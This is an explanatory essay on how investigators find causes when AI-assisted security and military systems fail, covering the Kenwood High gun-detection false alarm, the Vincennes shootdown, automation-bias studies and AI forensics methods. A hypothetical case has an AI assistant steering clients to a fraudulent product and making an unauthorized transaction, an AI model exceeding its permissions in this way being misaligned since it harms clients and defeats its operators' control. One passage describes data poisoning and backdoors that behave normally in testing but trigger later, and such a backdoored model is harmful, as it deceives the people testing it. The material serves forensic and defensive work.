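# Finding the cause when AI-assisted military and security systems fail

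## What investigators have to tell apart

Armed forces, police and schools use software trained on data to find things in sensor feeds, such as a vehicle in a satellite image, an incoming missile on radar or a gun on a security camera. Some of these systems only inform a person, and others can fire. When one contributes to harming the wrong people, a commander, an inspector or a court has to work out why. This is difficult partly because nobody wrote the trained model's rules by hand, and partly because people, databases and procedures usually stand between the model's output and the harm. Investigators draw on accident investigation, digital forensics, the psychology of automation and the law of responsibility, and specialists in each field tend to start looking in a different place. Most of their disagreements come up in the case of a false alarm at an American school, in which nobody died.

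### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. The school's cameras sent video to Gun Detect, a product of the Virginia company Omnilert that searches video for objects resembling firearms. The district had introduced it in 2023 and ran it on more than 7,000 cameras.

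The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) starts at 7:04 p.m., when Omnilert issued an alert. The company's monitoring staff had already looked at the image. A spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner, a local news outlet, that the image closely resembled a gun, so the staff verified it and forwarded it within seconds. Five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the notification. By 7:06, two district safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed the alert and cancelled it.

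The principal, Kate Smith, had not noticed the cancellation, and at 7:17 she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so that officer called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed and searched him, and found a crisp bag. Allen and three friends have sued, alleging that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them.

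Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* that Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended". Government Technology, a trade publication, quoted the school superintendent saying that the program "did what it was supposed to do" and the company calling the alert a "false positive". These statements are compatible. If the specification is to send possible guns to a person for checking, the product meets it when it sends a picture of a crisp bag and the person rejects it. But such a specification covers only part of what happened that evening, so an investigator has to look at the rest.

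### Five kinds of cause

A *model error* is a wrong output from the trained AI component, given the input it received. Kenwood had a model error because Gun Detect flagged a gun when there was none. How bad the error was is harder to settle. Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just the bag, had set off the alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) adds the object's reflective surface as a cause. Omnilert's spokesperson said that the image still looks like a gun to most people. Allen, who saw the image when police showed it to him, said that it looked like a bag of chips. The company declined to share it, citing its privacy policy.

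The students allege that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90 percent. A detector whose 90 percent scores are accurate will still be wrong about one in ten of the objects it scores that way, so a single false flag does not prove that the model is defective. A count of how often flags with that score turn out to be guns would help. The inspector general's figures are close to that count but do not provide it. Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged, and of the alerts forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If both rates describe the same stream of alerts, 10,000 flags would produce 400 forwarded alerts and fewer than four police calls. The students' complaint treats the low rate of police calls as a false-positive rate above 99 percent. Matthews points out that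 some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so an alert that did not require police was not always a mistake.

Investigators also have to judge a model by the input it received. Omnilert faces a separate suit over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, where its software allegedly missed the handgun. The plaintiff argues that the company failed to disclose how camera placement, lighting and distance limit detection. If no camera had a usable view of the gun, the model made no error on the images it received, and the fault lies with whoever placed the cameras or promised they would be enough.

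*Operator error* is a wrong reading, decision or action by a person using the system. At Kenwood, the obvious candidate is the principal, Smith, and another is the Omnilert reviewer who passed the image on. The Baltimore Banner reported the inspector general's findings that Smith opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video, paused to enlarge the image and tried to reach safety staff. Smith noticed the cancellation only after talking to police, who by then had cleared the grounds. Whether any of this was an error depends on the rule in force, and it is hard to say that Smith broke a rule the district stated in two ways within the week. A district spokesperson first said that Smith had followed protocol by going to the resource officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with central security staff. The district's later update described principals'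 notices as being for awareness only.

Allen's grandfather raised another possibility about the human step when he asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white. The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", reasoning that it does not consider race or gender. That finding does not cover the principal's decision. It is weak even for the software, since a detector can ignore race as a category and still make more mistakes on some people's images than on others'.

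An *integration fault* is a failure in how components, databases, displays and procedures were joined, though each part may work as specified. The Kenwood evidence seems strongest for this kind of fault. The cancellation went out as a text message, and the inspector general found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could overlook it. The students allege that Smith then sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, and a screenshot does not update when the alert's status changes. The precinct learned of the matter by telephone, which bypassed the alert system. Each part arguably worked, since Omnilert sent its alert, the safety office cancelled it, the resource officer followed up a report and the patrol answered a call.

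An *organizational cause* is a decision on staffing, training, procurement, tempo or oversight that made the failure likely. At the 2023 rollout, Baltimore County's head of school safety announced that alerts would go to administrators, resource officers and police because "seconds matter" (WYPR, *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week*, 2023). Charles County, also in Maryland, bought the same product that year but sends alerts only to its security team. Its safety director told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" and that the district had seen no false positives. Charles County is much smaller, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Inadequate training is the other possible organizational cause. Baltimore County's district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it produced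 no attendance logs, and the inspector general could not verify the claim. The students allege in their complaint, quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026), that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts. The district did describe a protocol after the event, but it is unclear whether the people receiving alerts at seven in the evening knew it.

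*Hostile interference* is deliberate action by an adversary that produces the failure. It is an unlikely cause of the Kenwood alert, which the inspector general's reported findings explain without any adversary, but it is a real possibility in war. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI, list three routes: an enemy may corrupt the data from which a model learns, feed it spoofed sensor readings during operations, or tamper with it so that it behaves normally in testing but misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. From the outside, each of these can look just like a model error, so investigators have to rule out interference before attributing a wrong output to the model's ordinary limitations.

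The Baltimore Banner quoted Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, as saying of Kenwood that when something really bad happens "you have multiple failure points". A simple test supports this. The police probably would not have come without the false flag, or if the Omnilert reviewer had rejected the image, the principal had seen the cancellation, the precinct had checked the alert's status, or principals had never received alerts at all. The event depended on each of these going as it did, so each is a cause, but the test gives no reason to call any one of them *the* cause.

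### Three questions in one word

People use "attribution" to mean three different things, and confusing them does a lot of harm in this field. One is causal attribution, a finding about what caused the event. The inspector general's account of the hand position and the overlooked text message is an example.

A court, by contrast, decides who must answer for the event. The students are suing the company, the county, the board of education and individual school and police officials, according to their lawyers' account in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. They seek damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The students' claims are still allegations, and even a complete causal account would not settle them, because liability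 also depends on what duty each party owed the students.

Investigators also have to treat an authority's announcements about the cause separately. When the superintendent said that the program had done its job, and when the district ordered retraining, both were telling the public where the problem lay. Such an announcement may come before or after the evidence. The superintendent spoke within days of the incident, and the inspector general reported the following month.

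Governments have faced the same problem with cyberattacks. In 2019 the Dutch government distinguished technical, political and legal attribution. Olejnik's *Dutch application of international rules to cyberspace warfare* describes technical attribution as the lowest level, political attribution as a government decision, and legal attribution as the most demanding. A state can therefore know who attacked it without saying so, or publicly blame someone on evidence that would not satisfy a court.

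Separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame protects the causal finding. If every named contributor becomes a defendant, witnesses have reason to keep quiet, and blame may fall on whoever was closest to the failure, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Medicine has long reviewed deaths and complications without assigning fault, and Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) extend this practice to clinical AI in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*. They reject what they call the "false choice" between blaming the software and blaming the clinician. Their reviewers trace where risk entered, from the patient's data through the output and the screen to the clinician's action, and then assign a correction with an owner and a deadline, an approach they describe as "blame-free but not accountability-free". Their trial of the method provides limited evidence. Two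 reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications across five illustrative cases, but the reviewers' initials match those of two of the framework's four authors.

### What "the AI" refers to

Gun Detect is a *decision-support system*, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, first with hand-built decision trees and now with trained models (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*). Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch a current version. Analysts ask for targets in an area, and the software combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, which a commander and a military lawyer weigh. A person authorizes every strike, but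 that person is choosing from a list the software has already ranked.

An *autonomous weapon system*, by contrast, can select and engage targets without human input at the time. Simple ones, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters, have existed for decades. Because nobody approves the particular target that an autonomous weapon strikes, investigators have to examine earlier decisions about design, testing and deployment. With decision support, they have to find out how much the person who approved the target checked first. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want closed.

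The same weapon can operate under human or automatic control. American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. Crews later had to engage aircraft manually but could still use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Some Ukrainian drones carry a module that takes over the final approach if jamming cuts the operator's link. Investigators should therefore establish early on which mode the weapon was in when it fired.

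Even when investigators know the mode, blaming "the AI" rarely identifies a cause they can act on. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir. Its computer-vision models detect and track objects, its language models read text feeds, and other models process further streams. Users set rules that trigger notifications and can query the platform in plain English. Suppose it reports a military vehicle at a farmhouse where there is none. The vision model may have misidentified a tractor, a language model may have misread a place name, a user may have set a careless rule, or the underlying records may be out of date. Only the first two are model errors, and they occur in different models that have different training data and need different remedies. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far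 as possible and name the particular system and its use.

That advice is right for investigators but incomplete. Wood and colleagues deliberately set aside the context in which a system operates. At Kenwood, a list of components would not have revealed the trouble, much of which arose between a cancelled alert and a telephone call. Investigators need to name the parts of the system, including the people, and trace what passed between them.

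There are four competing views about where to start looking for the cause. The first is that the people who made the decision caused the failure, because someone accepted a machine's output without enough checking (a tendency known as automation bias) or chose to act on it. The second is that the failure has a technical cause, which forensic work can find if investigators have the logs, the model and the means to run the event again. The third is that the cause lies in the organization and the design, which put an ordinary person in front of a confusing screen with too little time or training. The fourth is that investigators must rule out an attack before they accept any other explanation, because a capable enemy will try to make sabotage look like an accident.

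## The view that the people who decided are the cause

On this view, a wrongful strike happens because someone who had the authority to stop it went ahead. Software may have supplied a reading or a recommendation, but the person could have asked for a second look, waited or refused. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) takes roughly this position on decision-support systems. Critics worry that such systems lead officers to accept output passively. Kahn and colleagues reply that this is mostly human error, unless written procedures tell operators to follow the machine without thinking.

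People who hold the view also point out that only people have duties. A court martial can try an officer for failing to check a target, but a radar that shows the wrong thing has no duty to breach, and nobody can discipline it. They also worry about accepting "the system told me to" as a defence. Every AI system makes some errors, so officers would nearly always have an excuse, and they would have less reason to check the next target. This seems right, but it is an argument about deterrence. It could justify punishing an officer whose decision explains very little of what happened, so an investigator cannot use it to establish a cause.

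### What the law expects of commanders

Under the law of war, the people who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander who knowingly orders an attack on civilians is directly liable for it. *Command responsibility*, a separate doctrine, makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, holds military commanders liable if they had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States has not joined the court, but its Supreme Court upheld a version of the doctrine in 1946.

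The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to AI because it requires that a subordinate of the commander committed a crime. A targeting program cannot commit a crime, and an operator who sincerely believes its output usually has not committed one either.

The law can also excuse honest mistakes. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic on charges that included laying waste to northern Norway ahead of a Soviet advance that never came. It acquitted him of that charge because the danger had looked real on the information available at the time. Military lawyers still judge commanders by what they could have known when they decided, not by what came out later. An officer who sincerely believes that an airliner is a fighter does not intend to kill civilians, and most war crimes require something like intent. Whether the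 belief must also be reasonable depends on the offence and the legal system. Where it must, the software's record matters a good deal, because trusting a system that has usually been right is easier to defend than trusting one with known faults.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis combat system joined a powerful radar to computers and displays. The crew were in much the same position as people who use decision support today, though Aegis was not a trained model. It gathered and displayed information, and they had to judge it.

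Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, whose findings appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which most writers call the Fogarty report. His team had the ship's data tapes, so they could compare the system's data from each second with what the crew remembered.

The airliner took off at 10:17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late, from an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. A sailor checked the published flight schedule but missed the flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late. About three minutes after take-off, the petty officer who supervised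 identification reported a military transponder code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. (A transponder is a radio that answers a radar's query with a code.) The label "F-14" spread through the room. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge the comment.

Rogers told the regional naval commander that Vincennes would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed but wanted a warning first. The crew sent repeated warnings on the distress frequencies, and nobody answered. At 20 miles Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no fighter radar. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another petty officer began calling out that it was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key when it was about 10 miles away, less than four minutes after first learning of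 a possible threat.

| | Aegis data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending, with 7,800 feet the figure several people recalled |
| Speed | 383 knots at impact | About 445 knots and increasing |
| Transponder | Only a code of the type that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to F-14s |
| Position | Inside its airway, about 3.4 nautical miles off the centre line | Manoeuvring into an attack position |

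Fogarty's team could explain the false transponder code fairly well. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The device that queried transponders did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it remained set to receive signals from near the airfield. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the reply, and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal to the ship.

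The altitude reports were harder to explain, because the console of the petty officer who made them would have shown the altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. Fogarty also allowed a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out the range, which really was falling, and others took it for altitude. The figure of 7,800 feet matches the altitude of the wrecked aircraft 33 seconds after the missile hit. If the figure came from then, some of the crew recalled a number from after the shot as one from before it, which is a good reason to use data tapes as well as witness accounts.

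Fogarty attributed the error to people because the Aegis system had worked. He wrote that the ship might not have fired if Rogers had relied only on the data in Aegis. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, faulted the captain's air-warfare adviser for passing on the reports of descent without glancing at the readout directly in front of him. The adviser told investigators, "I had no reason to doubt them." The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies him as a Commander Lustig. When the findings leaked, the press also blamed people, as in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

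Commander David Carlson, who captained the nearby frigate USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and did not think it was behaving like a warplane. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he blamed Rogers's aggressiveness. Carlson's correct judgment is good evidence for the view that people are the cause. The evidence is weaker than it looks because he relied partly on how far from Sides the aircraft would pass, while it was heading straight for Vincennes.

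Kahn and colleagues go further and treat the case as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. They write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The 1988 record does not support this. The crew disregarded correct numbers, but Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", and a colleague later tagged it as an F-14.

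Fogarty found human error but no negligence or culpability, and recommended no discipline. Crist still sent the adviser a letter of censure, which was not formally a punishment, but Crowe advised withdrawing it and the defense secretary agreed. Crowe reasoned, much as the Nuremberg judges had about Rendulic, that given what was in Rogers's mind, "there was no other prudent or responsible course". He also held that Iran bore the principal responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crowe was not a detached reviewer. In his first public account, he had said the airliner was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with Fogarty's findings.

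### The reply from the same ship

The adviser should have looked at the readout, but it gave the current altitude without indicating whether the altitude was rising or falling. To find out, an operator had to compare numbers from different times, mentally or on a scratch pad, during a battle. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents to the way contractors develop military software. Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems of this kind, and recalled screaming at a boss at RCA about adding a rate-of-change indicator for altitude.

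The large screens that Captain Rogers watched could not show altitude in real time. He did not normally use the small readout, and relied on operators who were better trained to read it. That was a sensible division of labour, but it meant he could receive a wrong spoken report without seeing the altitude himself.

There is also a dispute about which aircraft some of the crew were looking at. Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. Ding describes evidence that Aegis then automatically switched it to 4131, a number Sides had entered, and that 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who then asked for 4474 would have got data on an aircraft that was in fact descending.

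The timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense report shows that one operator selected track number 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before the missiles were launched. The operator got data on an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, close to the crew's mistaken speed for the airliner, 445 knots. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of track numbers because the data never showed two aircraft sharing 4131, but that does not rule out a mix-up involving 4474.

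The match suggests that one operator was reading data for the wrong aircraft. It doesn't show that anyone else was, and nothing in the timeline shows that this operator's reading reached Rogers. Dotterway (1992) statistically compared the crew's recollections with the ship's data in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The results supported Rogers's belief that a track-number problem and a second aircraft explained the error, and Dotterway concluded that stress had mattered less than the Navy thought. Some of the evidence came from interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the answer.

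Ding counts more than 70 references to Rogers in Fogarty's 153-page report and none to RCA. This is a rough measure, since Rogers was a formal party to the inquiry and turned the firing key. The report also recommends considering showing altitude on the large screens and adding a transponder device that follows the selected aircraft, and Crowe wanted more work on the displays after seeing a mock-up. But nobody asked why the Navy had accepted the displays. The inquiry attributed the failure to the crew's mistakes and treated the design as something to improve, although the same evidence supported both conclusions.

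### How often people follow the machine

The Vincennes crew erred by departing from their machine's data. Most of the worry about AI is about the opposite error, that people will accept wrong output through automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia.

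Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft from partly hidden images, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

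People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent among those with a little more, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginners' overconfidence.

With two possible answers and random advice, the advice would have matched participants' first answers about half the time, giving them no reason to switch. If almost all the switching followed a disagreement, the 23 percent figure means that people switched in nearly half of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. But the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is close to guessing. Taking advice is reasonable for someone who is guessing, so not all of this switching counts as bias.

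In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those trials seem to include rounds where the advice was right, so the figures from a statistical model restricted to wrong advice are more useful. Its predicted rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The model adjusts for practice scores, which matters because cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the public 52 percent.

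Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that people under-trust machines more often than they over-trust them. That result is probably an artefact. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected number of trials is about 524, and the analysis uses 516. It therefore almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet was already right and the advice agreed. Counting those as rejections would make under-trust look far more common than it is.

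The comparison with the public is also limited because the two surveys took place three years apart and fewer than half of the invited cadets responded. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. Still, a large majority of each group did not adopt wrong advice on a task they could check, so the experiments do not support the claim that people nearly always follow the machine.

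That result may not hold in a command post. Ten rounds are too few to form a habit, and participants had not watched the AI succeed hundreds of times. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If that is right, people using a good system will have mostly stopped checking it by the time it makes one of its rare mistakes.

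### What a human decision explains

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes and 50 of the targets are wrong. A reviewer who approves 99 percent of recommendations, right or wrong, lets through 49 or 50 of the wrong targets. A more careful reviewer catches 40 and lets through 10.

The first reviewer's approvals are causes in the same sense as the Kenwood principal's call, because a refusal would have prevented each strike. But they explain very little, since almost the same people would die if the commander replaced this reviewer with automatic approval. Which people die depends on the system's errors and on whoever let the review become a formality. The careful reviewer, by contrast, usually catches such errors, so it makes sense to ask what went wrong the ten times they failed, and the answer may well be fatigue, haste or carelessness.

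Investigators therefore need to know a reviewer's approval rates for good and bad recommendations separately. The overall rate can mislead them, because a perfect reviewer of this system would approve 95 percent of its recommendations and could appear to be approving them without checking.

Mikey Dickerson, who founded the U.S. Digital Service, argues in Military Times that a person whose only function is to approve a machine's actions is "not a safeguard but a design failure". His example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It halted so often, with such unhelpful messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. They also pressed it during real malfunctions, and the machine gave six patients overdoses, three of them fatal. An inquiry that looked no further than the operator's keypress would have been accurate but nearly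 useless, since any operator with the same training and error messages would probably have done the same.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team thought they were following an Islamic State attacker in a white Toyota. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the team expected another attack.

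Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. People who expected a bomber had interpreted an aid worker's errands as preparations for an attack, much as the Vincennes crew had mistaken an airliner for an attacking aircraft. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the strike, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He called the strike an honest mistake, found no violation of the law of war, and left any discipline to commanders. In December 2021 the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, accepted two senior commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone.

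Said's public findings concerned how people had interpreted video and intelligence, and did not depend on any AI output. The inquiry examined the people who decided, as this view recommends, and found that they were wrong, but nobody was held accountable for the deaths. People who hold this view hope that keeping the blame on people will make them more careful. That depends on commanders being willing to call some mistakes unreasonable, and they declined to do so after both Kabul and the Vincennes.

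## The view that a technical fault can be found by forensic work

People who hold this view treat an AI system as physical evidence, much as crash investigators treat an engine. They think a failed component probably left traces in logs, stored images or the model itself, and that someone with enough access can find them. The Vincennes inquiry, for example, could check the crew's memories against the ship's data tapes.

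The main argument for this view is that engineers need to know which component to change. If an investigation finds that an analyst was careless, the analyst is retrained or reprimanded, which helps little if the next analyst gets the same wrong label. The component that seems to be at fault is often not the one that failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records on AI systems that write software, and found that many apparent model failures began elsewhere in the system. Retraining the model in such cases changes a part that worked, and the failure will probably come back.

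### What an investigator can reach

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sets out a method for investigating AI systems after an incident. The method begins with *investigator access*, meaning how much of the system an investigator can reach, because this limits every later step.

With white-box access, an investigator has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its saved earlier versions, its training data and the developer's training records. Usually only the developer has all this. Grey-box access covers the deployment: logs of inputs and outputs, the operator's instructions to the model, the documents it could look up and the actions it took. An organization that runs another company's model typically has this access, as a school district would with a gun detector it bought. With black-box access, an investigator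 sees only the inputs, the outputs and their timing. Regulators who arrive after the event often start with this. Access can also fall between these levels, since an investigator may have the weights without the training data, or the logs without the instructions.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun apply the whole method to an invented incident. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The developer, with white-box access, traces the steering to corrupted training examples and reports this with high confidence. The firm finds a suspicious document in the assistant's reference store, but the document alone does not reproduce the behaviour and the transaction checks ran as configured, so the firm's finding has medium confidence. The regulator can show that the assistant steers clients systematically, but can't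 tell whether the model or its inputs are responsible, so its confidence is low.

These grades are a rough guide, because a regulator with a thousand saved conversations could be very sure of what the assistant did and still have little idea why. Grading confidence in each claim makes more sense than grading each investigator, and the final report in the example does this.

### Which evidence disappears first

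Digital investigators conventionally collect the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt a 2002 internet guideline on this practice to AI systems, ordering the evidence from most fragile to most durable.

| | Evidence | Chances of recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the chips that run the model | New requests overwrite it, so recovery usually requires recording tools that were already in place |
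| 2 | The full input to the model, including instructions and retrieved documents | Vanishes with the request unless the system logs it |
| 3 | Messages in transit between the model and other software | Recoverable only if someone was already capturing traffic |
| 4 | Working memory of the host computer | Recoverable in principle, though current tools handle AI software poorly |
| 5 | Logs of requests and outputs | Usually easy to copy, if anyone had switched logging on |
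| 6 | Documents and databases that the model searches | Survive, but change as people update them |
| 7 | Records of an AI agent's actions, and its stored memory | Survive if the surrounding software keeps them |
| 8 | Model weights and saved versions | Stable, but out of reach for anyone who does not hold them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of training | The most stable, but usually only the original developer has them |

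Investigators should first collect the most fragile evidence they can reach, even when more durable evidence would prove more. The order of collection that suits services built on language models would need changes for a weapon. For example, raw sensor data would belong near the top, because a missile that carries the only copy destroys it on impact.

The people harmed by a failure are often the first to notice it but the least able to explain it, even before they face any legal or commercial barriers. The most fragile evidence is usually lost unless someone planned ahead to record it, and the developer usually holds the most durable evidence, which is often the most informative, especially about where a fault came from.

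### From preservation to a finding

After investigators collect the evidence, they preserve it. For files that do not change, such as model weights, they compute a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file, and record everyone who handles the evidence. For a database that is regularly updated, they take a dated snapshot.

A developer's updates are harder to deal with. If the developer has updated the model since the incident, an outsider who tests the current version is testing a different model and may have no way of knowing it. In the invented case, the regulator saved transcripts and version labels, then learned that the developer had already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for *model version attestation*, a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the exact model, settings and reference documents behind it. They say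 this capability does not yet exist.

Old test results have the same weakness. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about a system's reliability expires when the model, its data or its tools change. A manufacturer's accuracy figure may therefore describe an earlier version of the system than the one that failed.

In the analysis phase, investigators test possible causes against the evidence. Most of the causes Dehghantanha and Homayoun list are attacks, such as data poisoning, but they also include gradual drift in a model's performance. They add a null hypothesis that the model caused the harm while working as designed, without any attack.

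The hypothesis that the system was working normally deserves more attention than it usually gets. Suppose tests before deployment found that a classifier labels 2 percent of lorries as rocket launchers. It will keep making these errors even when nothing has broken. After a wrongful strike, investigators could run the same version on 500 images of lorries from similar conditions. If it mislabels about 10, it is performing as it did in the tests, and the more useful question is who decided that 2 percent was acceptable. If it mislabels 100, something has changed, perhaps the camera, the terrain or the model. A result of 10 would not rule out sabotage that affects only a few chosen images, but it would mean that there may be no broken part to find.

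In the last phase, reporting, investigators state how confident they are in each claim and what they could not examine. Even with white-box access, methods that trace an output back to particular training examples are often approximate in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat them as indicators rather than proof of cause. They are also cautious about their own workflow, which nobody has yet evaluated across a set of real investigations.

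### Running the failure again

Logs can show the order of events, but often not which step caused the failure. In *controlled replay*, investigators rerun the failure, changing one component at a time. This can distinguish between a wrong input, a wrong model output, a misleading display and a human misreading.

A drone films a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and compresses the image to send it over a weak radio link. On the ground, a classifier labels the vehicle a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.62. The analyst's screen shows a red launcher symbol, without the score or the picture. The analyst reports a launcher, and a strike kills the driver.

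Investigators have the drone's original image, the compressed copy, the classifier and the display software. They cannot usefully retest the original analyst, who now knows the answer, so they recruit groups of 20 analysts who have not heard of the strike. They hide the case among ordinary ones so that nobody guesses what the test is about.

| What investigators change | Result | What it implies |
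|---|---|---|
| Only the analyst | 16 of 20 report a launcher | Most analysts would have made the same report, so the original analyst's reading explains little |
| The input: the original image replaces the compressed one | The classifier answers "lorry", and none of 20 report a launcher | Compression contributed to the error |
| The model: the previous version replaces the current one | The same label and score, so the same screen | The latest update did not introduce the error, though both versions may share a weakness |
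| The display: it now shows the score and the compressed picture | 5 of 20 report a launcher | The screen hid information that would have led most analysts to doubt the label |

Two changes, the better image and the better display, remove all or most of the error. This does not establish that the classifier was sound and only had a bad picture to work with. To find out, investigators could show the compressed picture, without any label, to trained image interpreters. If 18 of 20 see a lorry, the picture contained enough information and the classifier made a model error. If the interpreters are split, the picture was too poor to support a confident answer, and the radio link is the better place to start repairs. The better image removes the error in both cases, so a successful swap shows that the replaced part contributed to the error, but not that it was defective.

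The same method would work at Kenwood. Investigators could send the same alert and cancellation to other principals' phones and count how many notice that the alert is no longer active. If most miss it, the principal's oversight was an ordinary response to a poor design.

Replay can also catch failures that an inspection of each component would miss. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed on its own. If investigators replay the case with the current procedure and the technician then does the right thing, they have found an integration fault.

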